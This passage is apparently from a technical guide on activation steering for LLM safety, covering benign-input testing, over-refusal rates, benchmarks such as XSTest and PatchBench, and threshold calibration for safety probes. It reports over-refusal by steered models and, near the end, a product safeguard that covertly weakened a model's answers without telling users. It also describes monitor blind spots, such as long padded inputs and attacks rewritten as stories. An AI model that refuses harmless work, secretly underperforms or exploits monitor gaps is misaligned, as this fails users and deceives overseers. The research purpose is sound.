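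This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that models tolerate a much stronger vector applied to the last prompt token than to the whole text. An edit this small may do too little, and training is meant to make up for that.

Bao and colleagues also train the strength together with the direction. Usually a developer trains a direction v, then generates hundreds of answers to find a good strength α for it, and repeats the search for every new vector. Training both at once can be unstable, because the edit is their product. When α changes by Δα and v by Δv, the edit changes by

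Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

The edit can explode if the direction v and the strength α both have high learning rates, and it hardly changes if both rates are low. Bao and colleagues worked out how each of these three terms grows with the model's width n, the length of its activations. The terms all stay at a useful size only if the product of the two learning rates stays fixed as n grows. In their scheme, the learning rate for v is proportional to 1/√n and the one for α to √n. A model four times as wide would therefore need half the learning rate for the direction and double the rate for the strength. The developer still has to tune some constants once for each layer of a model, but can then reuse them for every vector.

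On AxBench, the prompt-only vectors did better than vectors applied to the whole text. They also gave a better balance between general capability and resistance to prompts that try to suppress the concept. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could persist over contexts of about a thousand tokens. That is far shorter than the agent sessions of roughly 80,000 tokens in which Meek and colleagues tested their vectors, so the method may not suit long tasks.

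Bao and colleagues reduce the damage to an answer's quality, but they don't make the vector selective. They aim to bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer while the model still follows the instruction. A user who asks how to spend $10 would get a better-written answer than Golden Gate Claude's, but it would probably still mention the bridge.

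## Testing on inputs that lack the concept

Whichever design a developer picks, the only way to learn what it does to ordinary requests is to run the model on them and look at the output. Most published tests concern refusal, so the examples here mostly assume an intervention meant to make a model refuse more harmful requests. The developer runs each of these tests with steering off and then on, using the same prompts and settings, and compares the results:

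1. Unrelated prompts, such as recipes, translations and exam questions. They show a general loss of ability, which a count of refusals can't show, because a wrong answer isn't a refusal.
2. Benign neighbours by wording, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" They show whether the intervention reacts to alarming vocabulary, which recipes don't contain.
3. Benign neighbours by structure. A request for five ways to quieten a squeaky door with household materials has the same form as a request for five ways to silence a pistol, without the alarming words. Such prompts show whether the intervention reacts to the form of a request.
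4. Free-form answers, compared with the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts. They show changes in content, tone and detail when the model still answers.
5. A check for collapse on every output from the other tests. Repetitive nonsense isn't a refusal either, so a refusal count can score it as a success.

### How far the output moves on unrelated prompts

Exam scores are the usual measure for unrelated prompts, but they are blunt. Plain ablation, for instance, rewrote up to 88% of ordinary answers while MMLU hardly moved. A finer measure is the KL divergence from the unsteered model, which KL-then-steer uses as its training target:

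KL = Σ p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

As before, p is the unsteered model's probability and q is the steered model's. The developer runs both models on the same text and averages the result over many tokens and prompts.

As an invented example, suppose an answer to a harmless question can begin with only three words, and compare two edits.

| First word | Unsteered | Edit A | Edit B |
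|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "Here" | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

For edit A, the sum is 0.90·log(0.90/0.80) + 0.08·log(0.08/0.08) + 0.02·log(0.02/0.12), or 0.106 + 0 − 0.036, using natural logarithms. "Sure" remains the most likely word under both edits, so a model that always picks the top token would start its answer with the same word, but the divergence still reflects the change in probabilities.

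Edit B has a much larger divergence than edit A, even though B only swaps one friendly opening for another and A makes an apology six times as likely. A high divergence is a reason to read some of the answers, but a change that matters can be small enough to leave the divergence low.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, average the divergence over a span of 16 tokens, on neutral prompts that they don't use to measure the target behaviour. For small edits they give the approximation

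KL ≈ ½·s²·vᵀFv

where s is the strength, v is the steering vector and F (the Fisher information matrix) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. Two vectors of the same length can also have very different divergences, because the model may be much more sensitive to one of them.

### Over-refusal and neighbours by wording

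The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. For steering, the relevant figure is how much this rate rises above the unsteered model's.

Many studies measure how often a model refuses safe questions using *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Its 250 safe questions were written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target, such as gutting a fish, and some have a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Others ask for definitions or about historical events. The suite also includes 200 contrasting unsafe questions, such as how to kill a person rather than a Python process. Without them, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

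The over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model may object and then answer anyway. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38%, or about 60% if partial refusals count. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) searches the answers for a list of phrases, which takes less work but can't reliably separate full refusals from partial ones.

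An average over all ten types can also hide a high refusal rate on one of them. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions overall, but it refused 52% of those asking for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Developers can catch this by checking each type separately, although each type has only 25 questions, so a single refusal adds 4 percentage points to its rate.

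Finding no errors on a small test set doesn't rule out a low error rate. If a steered model refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

### PatchBench

XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests in general. A developer who adds steering to stop particular failures also needs harmless prompts that resemble the ones causing those failures, where the intervention is most likely to misfire. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind, *PatchBench*, in October 2026.

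The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts with weak harmful intent, which left 15,314. They ran these on eight open models and used a classifier called WildGuard to pick out the 6,380 answers that gave harmful help. A language model then compared pairs of answers from the same model to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, giving 400 confirmed failures. Each one is a prompt that a particular model answered instead of refusing, so there is a failure for steering to correct.

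For each failure, the language model Mistral Large generates 29 neighbours:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling
- 5 benign prompts with the same structure
- 5 benign prompts with the same alarming words

The benchmark has two scores. The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the share of the ten benign neighbours it does not refuse. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on HNCS and 0% on BNPS.

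Canesse and colleagues tested four methods: ungated steering, which adds a refusal vector to every prompt; CAST and AlphaSteer, which earlier sections described; and AdaSteer. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds one vector towards refusal and another towards compliance, and sets the strength of each based on how far the prompt's activation lies along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction.

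The first table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| Ungated steering | 95.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| CAST | 82.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

The second gives the percentage of benign neighbours that it answered.

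| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| Ungated steering | 66.8 | 63.2 | 47.8 | 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.4 | 91.4 | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 84.4 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 94.2 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 94.8 |

Ungated steering cut the share of benign neighbours that Gemma answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. With AdaSteer, Gemma refused almost the same share of harmful prompts but still answered 86.7% of benign neighbours, so most of that drop wasn't necessary for the extra safety. Llama refused about 88% of harmful prompts under either method, but its answer rate on benign neighbours was only 17.5 percentage points higher with AdaSteer than with ungated steering.

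No method did well everywhere. AlphaSteer had the best balance on Qwen, but on Llama it cut the share of benign neighbours answered from 97.1% to 73.8%. Its null-space constraint protects only prompts similar to its benign sample, and on Llama many of the benign neighbours were evidently not similar enough.

### What MMLU missed, and what it caught

The same study measured MMLU, giving the model five worked examples before each question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

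| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated steering | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.07 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.07 points and the share of benign neighbours that Llama answered by 26.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the intervention had no side effects. The gate presumably left steering off for exam questions but turned it on for harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

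The reverse also happened. AlphaSteer lost only 3 to 4 points on the benign neighbours with Mistral and Gemma, but about 10 points on MMLU with both models, so neither test can replace the other. Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss on mathematics problems with the same method, though on other models. Here the benign sample came from two public collections of prompts, and multiple-choice questions preceded by five worked examples may have differed too much from those prompts.

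### Wording and structure

Canesse and colleagues also split the losses on benign neighbours by type. On Llama, AlphaSteer lost little on prompts that shared a harmful request's alarming words, but a lot on prompts that shared its structure. The two types count equally in the overall loss of 23.3 points, so the loss on structural neighbours must have been well above that. XSTest has few structural neighbours, so testing on it could easily have missed the problem.

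The pattern of losses depends on both the model and the method. CAST lost more on structure in Llama and more on wording in Gemma. AdaSteer lost a substantial amount on wording in Llama, and ungated steering did badly on both structure and wording in several models.

Knowing which type fails gives a developer some idea of what to fix. If the losses come from structure, one likely cause is that the harmful calibration examples share a format, such as a list of options, that the harmless ones lack. Adding harmless examples in that format should help. If the losses come from wording, the harmless examples probably need more alarming vocabulary.

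### How far to trust the benchmark

A language model wrote the neighbours, and Canesse and colleagues checked about 50 of the sets by hand before fixing the instructions. When they regenerated all the neighbours with GPT-4o, the ranking of the methods averaged over the four models stayed the same, but individual results moved by up to about 10 points. On Gemma, for example, the share of benign neighbours answered under CAST fell from 76.8% to 66.4%. Differences of a few points between two methods on one model therefore mean little. The drop from 98.8% to 28.4% is far too big to be explained by the choice of generator, and with GPT-4o's neighbours the lower figure was almost the same, at 28.6%.

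WildGuard, which classified answers as refusals or non-refusals, matched the majority label of three human raters on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals, which accounted for most of its errors, so the true losses on benign neighbours are probably somewhat larger than the table shows. The scores also don't measure quality, so a wrong, evasive or incoherent answer to a benign prompt counts as a success unless WildGuard labels it a refusal.

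The results also depend on each method's settings, such as strength, layer or threshold, and the tables show one choice of settings per method. With a weaker ungated vector, the model would have refused fewer prompts of both kinds. The researchers chose the settings using separate prompts from the same families of neighbours, which a developer without such prompts couldn't do.

Tuning may also explain why AdaSteer performed better in its original study. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 94.4% to 97.9%, averaged over XSTest and a similar suite. On PatchBench, it lowered the same model's share from 97.1% to 65.3%. The prompts differ as well as the settings, since PatchBench's harmless prompts are modelled on requests that the steering had to block.

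The ranking also does not carry over to every model. On Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters), the trade-off between the two scores remained, but the methods' order changed. Ungated steering still answered 94.5% of benign neighbours but refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer refused the most harmful prompts (79.7%) and answered the fewest benign neighbours (74.8%).

### Comparing free-form answers

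Refusal counts and exam scores don't measure whether answers have become vaguer or less useful. To find such changes, the developer generates full answers with and without steering and compares them in two ways.

The rewrite rate is the share of harmless prompts for which the similarity between the steered and unsteered answers falls below a set limit, such as the 0.5 that Dang and Ngo used. The absolute rate depends partly on how much a model's answers vary without any intervention, so it works better for comparing two interventions on one model than for comparing models. If the product samples its tokens at random, the developer should first compare unsteered answers to the same prompt with each other, because those will differ too.

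Many rewritten answers are just as good as the originals, so the developer also needs to judge quality. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance to the user's instruction. The two scores catch different failures. A well-written paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge, given in reply to a question about tax, would score well for fluency but poorly for relevance. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models, using everyday instructions and 500 concepts to bring into the answers. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing larger side effects, on average across eleven measures.

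Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. When they added a vector made by subtracting averages to the smaller Gemma model, relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. Fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58, while the effect on the target concept stayed the same. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. A set of unrelated prompts should therefore include the languages that users write in, even if the vector seems to work equally well in all of them.

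### Checking for collapse

The collapse rate is the share of outputs that degenerate into repetition or nonsense. The compression test from the ablation section measures it with little compute, but it misses short fragments and nonsense that isn't repetitive, so someone should also read a sample of the outputs.

Collapse distorts the other measures. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers to harmless prompts are repetitive nonsense and 6 of the remaining 60 are refusals. The over-refusal rate is 6% across all answers but 10% among those that make sense, and the 40 nonsense answers are the bigger problem. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) sensibly measures refusal only among coherent outputs, reports the share of degenerate outputs next to it, and treats the refusal rate as meaningless if more than 25% of outputs are degenerate.

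Some outputs also never end. Raj stopped answers at 2,056 tokens and reran those that hit the limit with a limit of 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't finish on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. All these settings had passed a capability test, but it used multiple-choice questions, which don't need long answers and so can't reveal the problem. Raj excluded the unfinished answers before a judge scored the rest. That is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but a developer has to count them as failures.

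### Harmful requests as the inputs to protect

An intervention that reduces over-refusal must not change how a model responds to harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show that testing plain harmful requests isn't enough to check this. They tried five steering methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The methods reduced over-refusal and largely preserved fluency, exam scores and refusal of plain harmful requests. But when the researchers put a jailbreak in front of the same requests, the steered models complied much more often than the unsteered ones, even when they had built the vectors to preserve refusal.

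They found a similar pattern with vectors meant to make a model rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The steered models still answered well without any text, but irrelevant or misleading text caused them to err more often. In both cases the damage appeared only when the inputs differed from those used to build the vector. A developer should therefore repeat the important tests with jailbreaks, distracting text or whatever else users are likely to send. To check other behaviours, a developer could start with the 67 that Ong, Sim and colleagues scored.

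### Choosing a strength under a budget

The developer can also use these measurements to choose how strongly to steer. An earlier section outlined the loss budgets in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026). The full procedure is:

1. Divide the examples of the target behaviour into three sets: one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Divide the benchmark questions into a selection set and a confirmation set.
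2. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
3. At that layer, try several strengths, including zero, and measure the change in accuracy on each benchmark's selection set.
4. For each benchmark k and strength s, find L_k(s), the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy.
5. Allow a strength only if the lowest L_k(s) across the benchmarks is at least −ε, where ε is the budget. Among the allowed strengths, take the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.
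6. Freeze that choice and repeat the measurements on the confirmation questions. If the setting fails there, it has failed, and the developer doesn't go back and adjust it using the same questions.

An invented example shows how the budget works. All figures are in percentage points, and the last two columns refer to the benchmark with the lowest lower bound.

| Strength | Effect on behaviour | Measured change in accuracy | Lower end of the interval |
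|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 15 | −4.0 | −5.4 |

If the developer accepts a loss of at most 3 points, they pick a strength of 1. They reject 1.5 because the true loss could plausibly be 3.5 points, even though the measured loss is 2.2. A limit of 5 points allows a strength of 1.5, and a limit of 1 point allows only a strength of zero.

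Testing against a small limit on accuracy loss takes many questions. Suppose steering changes 5% of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1.1 points on each side, so a harmless setting will usually fail a 1-point limit. Narrowing the interval to half a point on each side takes about 7,700 questions.

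The confirmation step matters because choosing the best of several noisy measurements favours lucky ones. In Raj's study, the effects on behaviour held up, with the probability of the target answer changing by an average of 0.125 during selection and 0.124 on new questions. Capability held up less well, as the earlier table of budgets showed. The benchmark that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, for the other three models, so a budget based on one benchmark would have allowed stronger steering than the other benchmarks' limits allowed.

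Raj's budget covers only exam accuracy, but the method works for any measured loss. A developer could also require that the upper end of the interval for over-refusal on benign neighbours rise by no more than 2 points, and that the collapse rate stay below some limit. PatchBench suggests that the over-refusal limit would often determine the strength used for a refusal vector.

### Matched control vectors

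Even a successful setting leaves open whether the vector works because of what it represents, or whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. To find out, Raj compared 109 chosen settings with three kinds of control vector, drawing 20 of each kind for every setting:

- random directions with the same length as the real vector
- vectors built from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the two labels in about half the pairs, then scaled to the same length
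- random directions at whatever strength causes the same KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours

The real vectors changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the model. The control averages were all within 0.014 of zero, so the effects depended on the learned directions.

The control matched for divergence is the most useful one for judging harm to inputs that lack the concept, because it compares how much vectors change the target behaviour when they disturb the output on other inputs equally. Matching by length doesn't allow this comparison, since vectors of equal length can disturb the output to very different degrees, as the approximation with F shows. However, the match holds only for the prompts used to make it. Raj used 48 prompts, all about other behaviours in the study, and ordinary traffic might give a different divergence.

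Control vectors made by shuffling labels need more care because they can overlap with the real vector. If every pair of examples differs by the same vector, swapping the labels in some pairs and averaging gives a shorter vector along the same line. After scaling to the original length, the control either equals the real vector or points exactly the opposite way. The differences between real pairs vary more, but when Luo and colleagues tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only 4 of 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all 4 had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

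A real vector may therefore fail to beat some shuffled controls because they are nearly identical to it. This might partly explain why, in Llama 3.1, only 53% of Raj's settings clearly beat the shuffled controls, while 91% clearly beat random directions of equal length. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the controls and the real vector, which a developer can compute from stored activations without running the model again.

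A developer can run the same controls on the over-refusal tests. If random vectors with the same divergence cause as many refusals of harmless prompts as the real vector does, the disturbance itself is probably the cause, and a lower strength should help. If only the real vector causes them, its direction is responsible, and a gate or a cleaner vector is more likely to help.

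## Deciding whether to leave it on in deployment

An intervention can do well on all these tests and still make far more mistakes than useful corrections on live traffic. Test sets usually contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but nearly all requests to a deployed chatbot are harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many errors.

### A million requests

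CAST, the gated refusal vector, is a convenient example. In Qwen 1.5 1.8B, Lee and colleagues found that it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0% to only 2.2%. Suppose that one live request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones, and switching CAST on has these effects:

extra correct refusals = 1,000 × (0.907 − 0.458) = 449

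extra wrong refusals = 999,000 × (0.022 − 0) = 21,978

The model refuses about 49 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it refuses. That ratio depends heavily on the share of traffic that is harmful.

| Base rate | Extra harmful requests refused | Extra harmless requests refused | Wrong refusals per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44,900 | 19,800 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 449 | 21,978 | 49 |
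| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5 | 22,000 | 4,900 |

The number of wrong refusals hardly changes between the rows, while the number of correct ones falls by a factor of 10,000. If π is the base rate, the last column is

((1 − π) / π) × (rise in harmless refusals / rise in harmful refusals)

With CAST's figures, the second factor is 0.049, so wrong and correct refusals are equally common when about one request in 21 is harmful. Without the gate, the same vector would cause almost 1,800 wrong refusals for every correct one if one request in 1,000 were harmful. The gate greatly lowers this ratio, but the ratio may still be too high for deployment.

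Whether 49 wrong refusals for each correct one is acceptable depends on what the model is refusing. A developer might turn away 49 chemistry students to stop one person from making a nerve agent, but not accept the same ratio to prevent one rude poem. Each correct refusal is also worth less because the person can sometimes get around it by rewording the request or using another model.

The 2.2% is also uncertain because it comes from 11 refusals in 500 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, or roughly 11,000 to 39,000 wrong refusals per million requests. The prompts were easy everyday instructions, and harmless requests close to the target concept would probably add to the total.

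To estimate the base rate of harmful requests, someone has to read a random sample of traffic, because counting how often the gate fires isn't precise enough. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, harmful requests can trigger the gate on at most 0.1% of traffic, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten harmful ones, which would narrow the base rate only to between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 550.

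### Why a threshold tuned on balanced data fails

Lee and colleagues chose CAST's threshold by maximising F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen write F1 in a form that makes its dependence on the base rate explicit:

F1 = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + ((1 − π) / π)·FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, FNR is the share it misses, and FPR is the share of harmless prompts on which it fires. The multiplier in front of FPR is 1 on balanced data and 999 when one request in 1,000 is harmful.

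In the earlier comparison of two gates, the one that misfired on 5% of harmless prompts had a slightly higher F1 (0.92) than the stricter one that never misfired (0.89). If only 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, the looser gate's F1 drops to 0.03, while the stricter gate's stays at 0.89.

*AxBench* includes a milder version of this test. It measures F1 with the concept present in half of the examples, then adds 3,600 examples without it, reducing the share to about 1%. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for a direction made by subtracting averages, and from 0.77 to 0.28 for sparse autoencoder features.

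Even when recalculated at the right base rate, F1 counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. A simpler approach is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold from that. Suppose, for example, that a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold chosen on balanced data would be near the midpoint, 1.5. The table shows how different thresholds would perform on a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

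| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 933 | 66,740 | 1.4% |
| 2.33 | 750 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 3.09 | 464 | 999 | 32% |
| 3.72 | 236 | 100 | 70% |

A developer who can tolerate 1,000 false alarms per million requests has to set the threshold at 3.09, which misses more than half of the harmful requests. If that catches too few to be useful, the developer needs a better detector, because lowering the threshold would cause too many false alarms.

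### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Real scores don't follow a known curve, so the developer has to estimate the threshold from examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a way to do this with a stated level of confidence:

1. Choose the unit in which to count false alarms, such as a request, a conversation or an agent's whole task.
2. Collect m independent harmless units that played no part in building the detector, and record the highest score in each.
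3. Sort those scores from highest to lowest and consider using the r-th highest as the threshold, with the detector firing only on scores strictly above it.
4. For each r, calculate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds with 95% confidence. This is the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution.
5. Use the largest r whose limit is within the budget. If no r qualifies, leave the detector off.

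The strictest threshold available is the highest of the m scores. It is too low only if all m scores happen to fall below the level that the budgeted share of harmless units exceeds. With a budget α, the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep the chance below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a 5% budget (α = δ = 0.05) requires 59 examples, and a 10% budget requires 29. A 1% budget requires 299, a 0.1% budget 2,995, and a 0.01% budget 29,956. Budgets of 5% or 10% would be far too loose for a chatbot whose traffic is nearly all harmless, since 5% of 999,000 requests is almost 50,000 false alarms.

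These are minimums. With exactly 59 examples, the threshold is the highest harmless score, so a single odd request could push it above the scores of most harmful requests. In a test with 372 harmless requests, Gao could set the threshold at the 12th highest score and still be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%.

The choice of unit matters because false alarms accumulate. If a detector's false-alarm rate is p per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation with n independent checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, that is 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20. If CAST misfired independently on 2.2% of the messages in a harmless conversation, over a third of 20-message conversations would trigger it at least once. Real checks are not independent, so the true figure could be as low as p or as high as n·p. Taking the highest score in each conversation, as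 in step 2, avoids guessing where in that range it falls.

### What 59 examples do not establish

The 59 harmless examples don't show how many harmful requests the detector catches. Gao tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The detectors read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations just after it received such material and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it ranked a random successful attack above a random safe run 92% of the time. With its threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a successful attack.

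The calculation also assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration examples. For a 10% limit on false alarms, Gao calibrated on 100 harmless cases, enough for 95% confidence that the main detector's false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the main detector and 20% for a version that also used the text. Gao calculates that the main detector would do this badly less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

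An acceptable average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. A detector that used only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% across all tasks but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Slack rate is based on only 2 of 14 cases, so it isn't a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to check each group separately.

The result on missed attacks is weaker because the test produced only 38 positive cases, and Gao had decided in advance that it needed at least 40. Gao also counted ten attempts at each task as one unit, which suits an agent that retries but not one that runs once. Another test, on a benchmark of web tasks, had only 23 harmless calibration units, so the procedure left the detector off, and a dashboard would have shown zero false alarms, which is easy to mistake for success.

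AUROC is a poor guide for choosing between detectors too, because it averages over thresholds that a developer would never use. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a detector to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse.

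### Production detectors when inputs change

Google uses activation probes in live versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes only read activations, but a gate for steering depends on the same kind of detector. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They set thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks had a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of 2. A developer can derive such weights from the base rate:

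weight on false alarms / weight on misses = ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack, Google's ratio of 10 to 1 would make one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms on ordinary requests.

The weight given to missed attacks strongly affects what the detector catches. Kramár and colleagues first set it to 1, and the probe they selected for further tests flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding requests but missed 16.7% of short attacks. They raised the weight to 5 because their probes were missing too many attacks. The same probe then flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Even the lower rate of 0.2% would produce about 2,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests.

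Their most striking result is on very long inputs. They hid attack requests in prompts padded with code, then tested the probes on these and on harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. They had trained the probes only on much shorter text, except in the last row.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
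| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, using the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens (selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because harmless tokens far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 tokens score +10 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Using the highest scores avoids this but creates the accumulation problem from the previous section, because a million-token prompt has a million chances to produce a stray high score. The selected probe averages over short windows first, which smooths out isolated spikes. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

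A gate calibrated on short prompts will probably fail on long documents. Whether it fires too often or too rarely depends on how it combines token scores. Other changes in the input were harder to correct for than length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They used the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent uncertain cases to the language model. One combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the wide error bars make the ranking uncertain. A developer could use this design to gate steering, but it would add a short delay to uncertain requests.

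### Has anyone used steering in a live product?

Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have said publicly that a safeguard in a live product might use steering. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which it describes as a general-use model with extra safeguards in high-risk fields. The original system card, the document published with the model, also described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the card's examples of targeted requests, which included building pretraining pipelines and designing machine-learning chips.

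According to the card, this safeguard would, without informing the user, make the model less effective at such work through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that a classifier would trigger the safeguard, so any steering would have applied only when the classifier triggered it. The card's wording doesn't establish that Anthropic used a steering vector, because "such as" introduces a list of possible methods.

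*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is 300 requests per million, so at most 300 would be false alarms, whereas CAST in the earlier example would wrongly refuse about 22,000 harmless requests. But the estimate isn't a measurement from live use, and it doesn't separate correct interventions from mistakes.

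After widespread criticism, Anthropic reversed the safeguard within 48 hours, as thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The classifier now visibly switches the user to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the revision notes in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card confirm the switch to an Opus model. The criticism was largely about secrecy. Forethought argues that silently weakening answers plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's commitment that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to find, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer has no reason to complain about a safeguard.

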